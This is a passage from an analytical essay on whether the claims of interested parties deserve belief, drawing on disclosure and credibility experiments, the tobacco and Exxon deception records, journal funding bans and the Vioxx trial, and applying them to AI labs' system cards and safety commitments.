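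The type of tie may also matter. The French doctors' confidence fell, if at all, only when the abstract listed the authors' own ties, and many of those authors were company employees. The *BMJ* experiment also used employees as authors. Readers could reasonably worry more about a company that writes up the results than about one that only pays for the work, and AI labs write their own system cards.

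I think the most interesting possibility is that the psychiatrists had already discounted the trial before they reached the funding line.

Tijdink and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed a company was behind any trial of a new antipsychotic. If so, they learned nothing new from the disclosure. Consistent with this, even the abstracts without a funding line scored below the middle of the scale in both countries. For the same reason, a similar experiment on AI labs could find that reminding readers of a lab's interests has no effect, even if they already discount everything the lab publishes.

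On average, the psychiatrists rated their agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results at 8.0 out of 10. But those who agreed most strongly were no more likely to mark down the company's abstract. People's stated views on conflicts of interest in general are therefore a poor guide to how they will treat a particular document.

The Dutch experiment also varied the result of the trial. Psychiatrists rated credibility at 5.10 when the new drug was no better than an existing one, and 4.29 when it was better. This moderate difference suggests that they distrusted favourable results. However, the favourable abstract also reported very limited side effects, while the unfavourable one reported important side effects, and some psychiatrists may have found the unfavourable abstract more realistic for that reason.

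A company's favourable results deserve more discounting than its unfavourable ones, but the psychiatrists discounted favourable results by about the same amount whether or not the abstract disclosed company funding. This would be sensible if they assumed that companies had funded all such trials. Otherwise, they should have discounted favourable results more when the abstract disclosed company funding.

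Doctors also disagreed about whether the American internists were right to discount. The journal's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. The NEJM blog post replied that a trial involves more decisions than even an eight-page article can describe. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak one, and the trial would still look rigorous. The Incidental Economist accepts that discounting is rational if hidden problems are more common in company trials, but points out that readers can't work out how much to discount from examples of such problems. The experiments can't settle this either, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the doctors' beliefs.

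### Can a respectable partner offset a company's involvement?

Members of the public also say they care who pays for research. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a 2010 systematic review of 20 articles on financial ties in medicine. In most of the studies, people said they worried about such ties and wanted to know about them. The few experiments found that disclosing company funding lowered the perceived quality of research and trust in the researchers. Yet patients did not seem substantially less willing to enrol in a trial when they knew of a conflict of interest, so a drop in trust does not necessarily change what people do.

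Besley and colleagues then tested whether other partners could make up for a company's presence. They told 526 Americans about a planned study of small amounts of trans fats in food. The partners were some combination of the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organization. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fairly they expected the partnership to behave.

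Research with Kellogg's as the only partner scored 3.64 for perceived fairness. Adding the other three partners (a university, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists) raised the score to 4.56, but the same three without Kellogg's scored 5.29. Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered perceived fairness by 0.92 points, while including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41. Neither the university nor the government agency had a reliable effect on fairness. In a second experiment, 627 people read about research into possible health benefits of genetically modified grain. The results were similar, with Kellogg's lowering perceived fairness by 0.73 points and the Union of Concerned Scientists raising it by 0.27.

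Partners therefore helped somewhat, but didn't cancel the effect of the company's involvement. However, the fairness scale included a question about whether the partnership would slant its research to favour industry, on which any company would do badly. Participants also saw only a plan, not results, and weren't told who would control the data or decide what to publish. An outside partner with the right to publish whatever it found might have reassured them more.

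In a third experiment, 222 people described the partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. Among those whose partnership included Kellogg's, 69% called the company a problem, and 30% thought the other partners might keep it in check. One wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry". Nobody had told participants that Kellogg's had misled anyone, and the researchers had chosen it partly because students in a preliminary test liked it better than similar companies. Its low score is therefore evidence of distrust in companies generally, which an AI lab would probably face even if it had kept every promise.

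### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. Besley and colleagues cite *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) as evidence that disclosure policies may lower the quality of experts' advice.

An invented example shows how this could happen. An estate agent who earns more from a higher price thinks a house is worth $300,000 but tells the buyer it is worth $320,000. If she has to disclose her commission, she may expect the buyer to discount her estimate, and say $350,000 instead. A buyer who then subtracts $20,000 values the house at $330,000, which is further from the truth than the $320,000 he would have believed without the disclosure.

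Disclosure does harm in this example because the buyer discounts too little. He would do better if he anticipated the extra exaggeration, as listeners do in economists' models of cheap talk.

### Speakers who don't follow their own advice

Funding gives a source a motive to mislead, but it is not evidence of how that source has behaved. Experiments on hypocrisy more closely resemble the case of a lab that abandons a stated position, because participants learn that a speaker's conduct doesn't match their words.

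In *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), Attari, Krantz and Weber tested whether researchers' own energy use affects how credible people find them. They ran two large online surveys, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants imagined a talk in which a leading researcher advised the audience to save energy, then read one of 18 versions of what followed, Attari writes in Behavioral Scientist's *No One’s Perfect*. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher who used little energy at home averaged +0.55 and one who used a lot averaged 0.00.

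Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, repeated the experiment with 3,646 Americans and found a similar gap, +0.51 against +0.07. This time the researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. For five of the policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when the researcher used a lot of energy. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07, which could have been chance.

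Hypocrisy damaged the researcher's credibility much more than it reduced support for the proposal. Credibility fell by 22% of its scale, while policy support typically fell by about 5% of its scale. Part of the fall in credibility was almost automatic, because one of the six statements used to measure it was about whether the researcher's behaviour matched the advice. The fall in policy support is a better guide to whether people disbelieve a claim because of who makes it, though it is an imperfect measure of belief because support also depends on values.

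The participants had some reason to react, because a researcher who lives as though energy use doesn't matter may not sincerely believe the warning. But his personal energy use is weak evidence about whether his climate measurements are correct.

In another experiment, Attari and colleagues tested whether a researcher could regain credibility. They told 1,772 people about a researcher who had flown often or used a lot of energy at home, and who had since changed completely, partly or not at all. Complete and partial change both raised the researcher's credibility to about the level of one with a low carbon footprint. For home energy use, partial change meant only switching to efficient light bulbs and adjusting the thermostat to use less energy.

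This looks encouraging for a lab that restores a commitment it had weakened, but the two cases are only loosely comparable. Participants learned about the old behaviour and the reform in one short story, so they had never relied on the researcher and then felt let down. The researcher had also never promised to use less energy. Attari and colleagues note that they have not yet assessed how long the effects last.

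### Apologizing and denying

How an accused person responds also affects how much trust returns. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of an accountant's job interview. Staff at her former employer said she had filed an incorrect tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others heard that she had done it intentionally (a failure of integrity). She then either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

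Apology generally worked better when she was accused of a failure of competence, and denial when she was accused of a failure of integrity. The match between accusation and response explained roughly a fifth of the variation in how honest students thought she was, but only about 4% of the variation in their willingness to hire her and about 2% in their willingness to give her responsibility. It made no clear difference to how competent they thought she was.

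Kim and colleagues explain this by how people interpret a single act. Skilled people sometimes make mistakes, so one error doesn't prove incompetence, and an apology adds a promise to do better. But people tend to think that only a dishonest person would cheat, so one admitted act of cheating seems to prove dishonesty. In Bayesian terms, they put the probability that an honest person would cheat close to zero. If an audience judges broken promises this way, a single reversal could destroy its belief in a lab's honesty, even though honest labs sometimes have good reasons to change course.

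Doubts about one quality also spread to others. In a preliminary study with 71 students, an unproven accusation of either incompetence or dishonesty lowered ratings of both the accountant's competence and her integrity. This may be partly because the researchers stopped the video right after the accusation, leaving students to guess at the rest. Still, the result suggests that people may not separate a lab's reliability, honesty and technical skill as carefully as they should.

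In a second experiment, the researchers revealed whether the accountant was actually guilty. Trust recovered better if she had apologized when guilty and denied the accusation when innocent. A lab that has published a weaker policy can't plausibly deny the change, so it can only dispute what kind of failure it was. Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pause commitment suggested poor forecasting, which people may forgive more easily than a failure of integrity. Its critics could describe the same change as a betrayal. The researchers decided which description students heard, so the results don't show whose version people believe when the two sides disagree.

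The accountant was also one person whom the students had just met. In a review of research on organizations, Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi similarly report that failures of integrity reduce trust more than failures of competence do, and that apologies do less to repair the damage. They add that people find an apology more sincere when it refers to changes in procedure. Fuoli and colleagues contrast the experiments with the advice of crisis communication specialists, who have generally recommended apology as the best way to restore a company's image.

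### From short summaries to long technical reports

None of these experiments used an AI company as the source or told participants that the source had broken a promise. Participants also made quick judgements. The doctors read abstracts and the others read a few paragraphs or watched a video, whereas an AI safety researcher may spend days on a system card and already know the lab's history well.

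More detail could make the source matter less. The internists responded strongly to the quality of a trial's methods even when they read only an abstract, and a long report gives an expert much more to check. Experts may also be more skeptical whatever the source. In the Dutch experiment, psychiatrists with research experience rated the abstract's credibility 0.6 points lower than other psychiatrists did, regardless of who had funded it.

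But a longer report also involves more decisions that the reader can't see, such as which tests the lab left out or how hard it tried to make the model misbehave. Besley and colleagues assume that people judge research by who the partners are when they lack the time or ability to assess the science. Experts who can't rerun a lab's tests are partly in that position, and might reasonably rely more on the lab's reputation for the parts of the report that they can't check.

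A direct test would show AI safety researchers the same system card under different labs' names and remind half of them, chosen at random, of a real reversal by the lab named on their copy. The researchers would then estimate the probability that particular claims in the card were true. They could check some of these claims against the evidence provided but would have to take others on trust.

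## What happened to the word of tobacco and oil companies once their private knowledge came out?

The experiments on funding and hypocrisy measured people's reactions within minutes. Tobacco and oil companies have left a much longer record. For decades they publicly played down the dangers of their products, and internal documents later showed how much their own staff had known.

### The tobacco companies' promise

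In the early 1950s, experiments on mice brought wide publicity to the theory that smoking causes lung cancer. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. On 4 January 1954 the industry placed a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers.

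In *TIRC Announced*, a text held in an archive of industry papers, tobacco companies wrote that they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. They also addressed the obvious worry about their motives by promising to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", put "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of it, and appoint advisers with no interest in the cigarette business.

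The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it for them, one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. In 1964, after the US Surgeon General reported on smoking and health, the committee became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Blowing Smoke*, the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's history of the report and its aftermath, argues that the companies had begun a strategy of paying for endless research instead of acting.

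A smoker who read the advertisement in 1954 could see that the companies had money at stake, but not that a public relations firm would run the research. Even a smoker who discounted the reassurance might have put some trust in the promise, because independent scientists would have been a real check on the companies if they had controlled the research.

### What an industry tie predicted

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of the University of California later measured how closely authors' conclusions followed their ties to the tobacco industry. Their 1998 study, summarized in BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, covered 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995 on the health effects of passive smoking, or breathing in other people's smoke. Of these, 39 concluded that it was not harmful.

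| Authors' ties to the tobacco industry | Reviews | Reviews that found no harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| None known | 75 | 10 | 13% |

Passive smoking does cause disease, so the last column shows how often each group wrongly called it harmless. Even if authors with industry ties would always have found no harm when there was none, a reassuring review by them would have had a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.07, enough to raise a reader's belief that passive smoking was harmless from 50% to 52%. The same conclusion from authors without ties could have had a ratio of up to 7.5, enough to raise that belief from 50% to 88%.

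The authors with industry ties therefore behaved almost exactly like the strategic lab in the earlier worked example, which calls every model safe. They weren't necessarily lying. The industry may have changed their conclusions, or hired people who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous. These explanations reflect very differently on the authors, but a reader who wants to know whether passive smoking is dangerous should discount their conclusion equally under both.

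Readers could apply the discount only if they knew about the industry tie, and three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding. Specialists sometimes knew anyway. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviewed a book by P. N. Lee, who had argued for years that passive smoking posed no hazard. Law told readers that Lee was a tobacco industry consultant, called the book misleading for not revealing this, and warned that it was not an independent review. So at least some experts discounted industry science before the companies' internal papers became public.

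### The documents and the court ruling

Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to hand over internal papers, and settlements in 1998 put millions of pages into public archives. Researchers found that some apparently independent work had come from the industry.

In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association published reports concluding that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. The reports were credited to J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor, as editor. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) used industry papers and court testimony to show that the company had written them. The industry's American trade association also helped arrange for Boddewyn to present the findings to Congress.

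According to Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, the tobacco company RJ Reynolds similarly started a study of people's exposure to smoke in 16 cities and kept substantial control of it throughout, as part of an industry plan to block a federal rule on workplace smoke.

Discoveries like these can do more damage than a declared conflict of interest. Readers can allow for bias when a company's name is on a report, but once they learn that companies have hidden behind professors and associations, they have some reason to suspect any finding that suits the industry, even when it comes from people who are independent.

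The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999, and the trial lasted nine months. One dispute was over the Frank Statement. The companies argued that their pledges had not been false when they made them, and that they had gone on to fulfil them. A lab might offer the same defence for an abandoned commitment, but in this case the government had decades of internal papers it could use to answer it.

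On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had committed civil racketeering through a long-running scheme to defraud the public. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* describes how she found, in a 1,682-page opinion, that they had covered up the health risks of smoking for decades. An appeals court upheld the main findings in 2009. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reports that Kessler found Philip Morris, RJ Reynolds and three others liable, but not Liggett, the smallest defendant. Liggett had broken with the industry in 1997 by admitting that smoking causes cancer.

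Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. They appealed repeatedly, and the corrections did not run until 2017 and 2018. Investors did not seem worried by the finding. Tobacco share prices reached new highs after the ruling, according to FindLaw's *A judge accepts a claim paralleling the mafia and the tobacco industry*, probably because Kessler had not made the companies surrender past profits. Share prices are a poor measure of belief, though, because people can think a cigarette company lies and still buy its cigarettes.

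### From discounting to exclusion

Some institutions went further than discounting and refused to consider the industry's research at all.

The American Thoracic Society, a body of lung specialists, barred tobacco-funded studies from its journals in 1995. By 2000, a British charity, the Cancer Research Campaign, was withholding grants from university departments with close links to the tobacco industry. King (2000), one of the charity's directors, argued in *Why journals should not publish articles funded by the tobacco industry* that journals should refuse the industry's papers too. In the same debate, two editors argued that journals should instead publish such papers and disclose who had paid for them.

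*PLoS Medicine* banned research funded by the tobacco industry in 2010. Its editorial, *A New Policy on Tobacco Papers*, acknowledged that two prominent journals disagreed. The *BMJ* regarded a ban as censorship. *Tobacco Control*, the leading journal in the field, did not want the industry to be able to call it biased, and saw little sense in singling out tobacco when food and drug companies also had large interests in research. Godlee, Malone and colleagues (2014), in *Journal policy on research funded by the tobacco industry*, later announced that the *BMJ* and three of its sister journals would stop considering such studies, and noted that *Tobacco Control* had already done so.

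The journals gave different reasons. The editors of *PLoS Medicine* argued that tobacco kills half of all smokers, so a tobacco company's research cannot have a health aim and is "essentially advertising" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *PLoS Medicine journal bans tobacco-sponsored research*). This argument would apply equally to a tobacco company that had never misled anyone.

Trish Groves, who edited one of the four journals that followed, explained the decision in The Conversation's *Medical journals refuse to publish tobacco funded research*. She said that internal documents showed the companies were still playing down the risks, and that journals had published potentially biased studies without realizing that funders that "sounded independent and academic" got most of their money from the industry.

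Even after the documents and the ruling, few leading medical journals barred tobacco-funded studies. Reporters from the *BMJ* and the Investigative Desk, a group of Dutch journalists, checked the policies of 40 and found that only eight did, according to the BMJ Group. Six of the ten respiratory journals had a policy on tobacco, compared with one of ten in oncology and none of ten in cardiology, although smoking is a major cause of both cancer and heart disease.

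Governments agreed by treaty to restrict the tobacco industry's role in policymaking. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control came into force in 2005, and its Article 5.3 requires member countries to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with them. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Because Article 5.3 is about policy, it doesn't settle how much weight a particular study deserves.

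### Does exclusion shut out sound work?

A ban applies to good studies as well as bad ones. A reader who ignored everything by Lee, whose book Law criticized, would have missed a reasonable estimate of the risk from passive smoking. In 1986 Lee and co-authors pooled the published studies and estimated that passive smoking raised the risk of lung cancer in non-smokers by about 30%. Two leading epidemiologists, Peto and Doll, put the increase between 20% and 50% in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply* (1986) and called Lee's estimate consistent with theirs.

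But Peto and Doll also noticed that Lee's paper mentioned only the biases that might make passive smoking look more harmful than it was, although bias could also make it look less harmful. A careful reader could have accepted the paper's calculation, which was sound, and discounted its one-sided discussion, but most readers don't have the expertise to do that.

The epidemiologist James Enstrom thinks critics rejected his work because of its funding. In 2003 the *BMJ* published a study he wrote with a colleague on secondhand smoke and mortality in California. The American Cancer Society, which had supplied the original data, attacked it as a tobacco industry study. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom replies that it was a university study and that the industry played no part in conducting, writing or publishing it.

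Campaigners responded by pointing to the funder's history. Part of the money had come from the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids said the industry had created to lead its efforts to discredit research on secondhand smoke. State attorneys general had the center shut down under the 1998 settlement. The campaign added that the industry had funded almost every study finding that secondhand smoke does not cause disease. That is a good reason to be sceptical at first of another industry-funded study with the same finding, but it doesn't show an error in this one. The Cancer Society made the more useful criticism that its own data were unsuitable for studying secondhand smoke. Other scientists can assess that objection whatever they think of the funder, although Enstrom disputes the society's claim that it warned him.

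Supporters of excluding tobacco-funded research have two better arguments than guilt by association. First, an editor sees only the finished paper, and cannot tell which studies a company started and dropped or how it chose its comparisons. Nicholas Hopkinson, a professor of respiratory medicine quoted by the BMJ Group, points to the industry's "long-standing history of dishonesty", which makes the worst assumption about those hidden choices more plausible. Second, a ban would remove relatively little evidence, because universities and governments pay for plenty of research on smoking. If one sound estimate were lost, others like Peto and Doll's would remain.

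The second reply is weaker for new products, because the manufacturer may be almost alone in studying them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still weighs tobacco companies' own evidence on new products, as a 2009 law requires. In 2019 it allowed the tobacco company Philip Morris International to sell IQOS, a device that heats tobacco without burning it. In 2020 it let the company advertise that smokers who switch completely to IQOS reduce their exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused to allow the claim that switching lowers the risk of disease.

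The FDA accepted one claim and rejected another from the same distrusted industry. Other laboratories can measure the chemicals a device gives off, but it takes decades to find out whether its users develop less cancer. The agency's staff reviewed the company's studies, and the law required the agency to consult outside advisers and invite public comment before permitting such claims. It could also demand further studies once the product was on sale. Journal editors have none of these powers, so an editor can reasonably refuse a paper even when a regulator should examine its data.

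### Exxon's projections and its public statements

Oil companies have faced a similar accusation since 2015, when journalists uncovered memos from the late 1970s onwards in which Exxon's scientists warned of dangerous warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined how accurate those scientists had been. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 16 temperature projections, dating from 1977 to 2003, in 12 of those sources. Exxon's scientists made 12 of the projections using models they had built or run, and took the other four from outside research.

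Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, and called the two consistent if any difference was within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were consistent. Some documents gave high and low scenarios as well as a central one. If each graph or table is counted only once, ten of 12 (83%) were consistent. Of the six projections that were not, two were too high and four too low, so the scientists showed no general tendency to exaggerate warming. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as in academic and government models.

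The company's leaders told the public something different. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was not yet "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, still spoke of uncertainty about "what the principal drivers of climate change are".

Exxon replied that critics who say it "knew" are wrong. According to Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming*, a spokesman said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers available to the public. Common Dreams quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which he accused critics of "recasting well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

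The reply is partly convincing. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, so much of the supposedly secret knowledge was available to anyone who read climate journals. The models' accuracy is also clearer now than in 2000, when several of the projections were less than 20 years old. But few people read climate journals, and it isn't clear from the reply why Raymond doubted that reasonable predictions were possible when his own scientists had been publishing them and none of their projections allowed for a future without warming.

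Naomi Oreskes, who co-wrote the study, once consulted for a law firm that represents several of the governments suing oil companies. Exxon has called this a "blatant conflict of interest". The firm says it paid her for three and a half hours' work in 2017. Supran and colleagues also received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Anyone who discounts Exxon's claims because of its interests should consider these interests too, but they make little difference to the main result, because the documents and temperature records are public and other scientists had already posted similar comparisons on Twitter.

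Ed Garvey, who worked on Exxon's climate research in the late 1970s, told Scientific American that the company never tried to steer his team. He called the difference between its science and its publicity a corporate "two-headedness". If he is right, people who distrusted everything Exxon said would have been wrong about its technical papers, which deserved more belief than its chief executive's speeches. Similarly, an AI lab's researchers might write an accurate system card while its executives or lobbyists give a rosier account of the same model.

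Newly disclosed papers suggest that Exxon kept making misleading claims, though of a different kind, after it accepted climate science. Kusnetz (2026), in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*, reports that the attorney general of Massachusetts included the papers in court filings. They contain testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist on the company's project to make fuel from algae. Asked about a press release that presented the fuel as a workable answer to climate change, Weissman called its clauses "patently false" and added, "I told them so", according to Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*. Regunberg advocates for the lawsuits, and no court has yet ruled on this evidence.

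### Where the climate lawsuits stand

Courts have so far done much less to oil companies than to tobacco companies. Exxon won the one major trial over its climate statements, in New York in 2019. But that case concerned what the company had told investors about the costs it expected from future climate rules, not whether it had misled the public about the science.

Dozens of American cities, counties and states have brought broader claims. Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law scholars, noted in September 2026 that none of them had gone to trial. In the most important case, Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Exxon and Suncor in 2018 for damage from climate change and for allegedly deceiving the public about it. Colorado's supreme court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies took it to the US Supreme Court.

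The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether federal law rules out state claims over the effects of global emissions. It also asked whether it has the authority to hear the case this early. The eight justices who heard the arguments on 5 October 2026 appeared divided, according to *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026), and they had not ruled by November. The Center for Climate Integrity (2026), in *Supreme Court justices question Big Oil’s bid*, reports that Justice Elena Kagan called the case "Chapter 3", after the suits against tobacco and opioid companies. The center supports the lawsuits, and the Justice Department has asked the Court to end them.

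The justices' ruling will affect whether other courts get to decide if Exxon told the truth, though the justices are not deciding that themselves. A broad victory for the companies could end most of the cases before discovery, when each side must hand over documents. A narrower one might stop claims about emissions from other states but let the deception claims proceed.

Multnomah County (2026), the plaintiff, announced that on 2 November 2026 Oregon judge Adele Ridenour rejected all but one of more than 20 requests to dismiss its $51 billion suit. Ridenour reasoned that emissions help to explain how the county was harmed, but that the conduct at issue is what the companies said and failed to say.

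### How long did it take, and what changed people's minds?

Journals first refused tobacco-funded research 41 years after the Frank Statement. The fraud ruling came 52 years after the statement, and the *BMJ* changed its policy after about 60. Exxon's earliest known projections stayed out of public debate for 38 years. More than a decade after they emerged, no court has found that the company deceived the public about climate science.

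Some specialists discounted the tobacco industry's research before its internal documents came out. Law was already warning readers about an industry consultant in 1993, and the American Thoracic Society acted three years before the archives opened. These specialists could see who benefited and that the industry's results always leaned the same way. The documents seem to have mattered more to institutions that had defended openness, because the documents showed that disclosure rules had not been working. Even after the documents came out, the *BMJ* accepted tobacco-funded papers for about 15 more years.

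Public changes of position played little part in the companies' loss of credibility. In 1999 Philip Morris began to acknowledge the scientific consensus that smoking causes cancer, and Exxon's executives now accept that the planet is warming. These changes brought both companies closer to the evidence, whereas a lab may weaken a safety commitment without any change in the evidence about its models. The closest parallel to a lab's abandoned promise is the pledge of impartial research in the tobacco industry's Frank Statement, and critics could show how far the industry had departed from that pledge only after they saw the companies' private papers.

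Nobody seems to have measured how much these revelations lowered belief in the companies' later claims. Bans by editors don't measure what readers believed. A before-and-after survey would have been hard to interpret, because by the time the tobacco archives opened, the Surgeon General's conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer was more than 30 years old. People had good reasons to reject the industry's denials even if they knew nothing about its conduct. To isolate the effect of the documents, researchers would have had to show them to some people and not others, as in the experiments on climate researchers' credibility, and then ask both groups about a claim that independent science hadn't already settled.

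### Where AI labs differ

Tobacco and oil companies spent decades publicly denying or questioning that their products were dangerous. Several AI labs say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, and Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates in August 2026. A leaked memo in which a lab's scientists worried about disaster would therefore reveal little that the lab hadn't already said. To be as damaging as the tobacco papers, it would have to show that staff thought a particular model was much more dangerous than its system card stated, or that they knew a safeguard didn't work. A memo could also discredit a lab by showing that its executives exaggerated a danger to attract customers.

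Outsiders also depend more on AI labs for evidence than they did on tobacco and oil companies. Epidemiologists could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers without the tobacco companies' help, and academic climate models were about as good as Exxon's. But outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the lab gives them access. Ignoring everything labs publish would therefore discard much of the evidence on the most capable models, so the FDA's practice of ruling on each claim separately is a more useful precedent than the journals' bans.

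AI labs' claims also go out of date much faster than tobacco companies' did. Cigarettes changed little enough between 1954 and 1998 that old documents were still relevant to current products. AI labs replace their leading models within months, so internal papers that took even five years to reach a court would describe models that few people still used. The papers could show whether the lab had been honest, but they would come too late to help anyone decide whether to believe its claims about those models.

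## Why do regulators still rely on drug companies' own trials?

Medicine would lose far more by refusing drug companies' research than it lost by refusing the tobacco industry's. In the United States, drug and device companies fund six times as many clinical trials as the federal government does, according to Devji and Busse's *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). The FDA bases most of its drug approvals on trials that the drug's maker designed, paid for and ran.

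The FDA still relies on drug companies' own trials, although the companies have concealed unwelcome results more than once. Doctors reading a company's article have to decide how far to trust the company, but the FDA can demand the trial plan and individual patients' records, and it can keep the drug off the market if it doesn't like what it finds.

### How far company trials lean towards the company

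In 2017, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues. The review pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that others paid for. In the results below, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that something was true of company studies 27% more often than of the rest.

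| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

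Standard measures of study quality don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomized patients, followed them up or avoided selective reporting, and the companies' studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment). Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

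The choice of comparison can hide such a bias. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of company-funded trials, most of which compared the drug with a placebo, a different dose of the same drug or another of the company's own drugs, rather than with a rival's drug.

The evidence is less consistent in surgery. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research. Five found that sponsored trials were more often positive, and six did not. Those six included the only two studies that had searched for trials systematically.

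Company trials give favourable results 27% more often than independent ones, a small gap beside the roughly sevenfold one in the reviews of passive smoking. But how much to discount a company's trial depends on the reason for the gap as well as its size. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. A favourable independent trial then raises belief that a drug works from 50% to 89%. Company trials would be favourable about 57% of the time instead of 45%. If all the extra favourable results were for drugs that don't work, a favourable company trial would raise belief only to 70%. If companies were instead better at picking promising drugs to test, it should raise belief to 94%, more than an independent trial would.

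The pooled figures can't settle which is closer to the truth. For that, somebody has to look inside particular trials.

### Vioxx and the missing heart attacks

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*.

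The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, mainly to see which caused fewer stomach and bowel problems. The results, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000, showed about four times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen. The article presented this as evidence that naproxen protected the heart. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so its data couldn't show whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them.

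The article also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. Including them raises the count from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, according to a notice the journal's editors published five years later (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), in *Expression of Concern*). The omission changed the overall result only modestly, but it gave more support to the article's reassuring suggestion that the extra risk was confined to patients who should already have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among the other patients, including the three heart attacks raises the Vioxx count from nine to 12, against four on naproxen. The editors called the article's distinction between the two groups misleading, although even the corrected difference among the other patients could have been due to chance.

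The FDA made the three heart attacks public in February 2001. The editors saw them that year but assumed the authors had learned of them too late. In November 2005, a company memo that emerged in a lawsuit showed that at least two authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. According to CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, Merck answered that the heart attacks had happened after the trial's cut-off date. That defence is reasonable on its own, because a date fixed in advance stops researchers from choosing when to stop counting. But the editors also learned from a computer disk that someone had deleted other data on heart problems two days before the article was submitted.

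Jeffrey Drazen, one of those editors, later advised judging a trial by its full report. That advice would not have helped readers of the VIGOR article, because they could not see what was missing from it.

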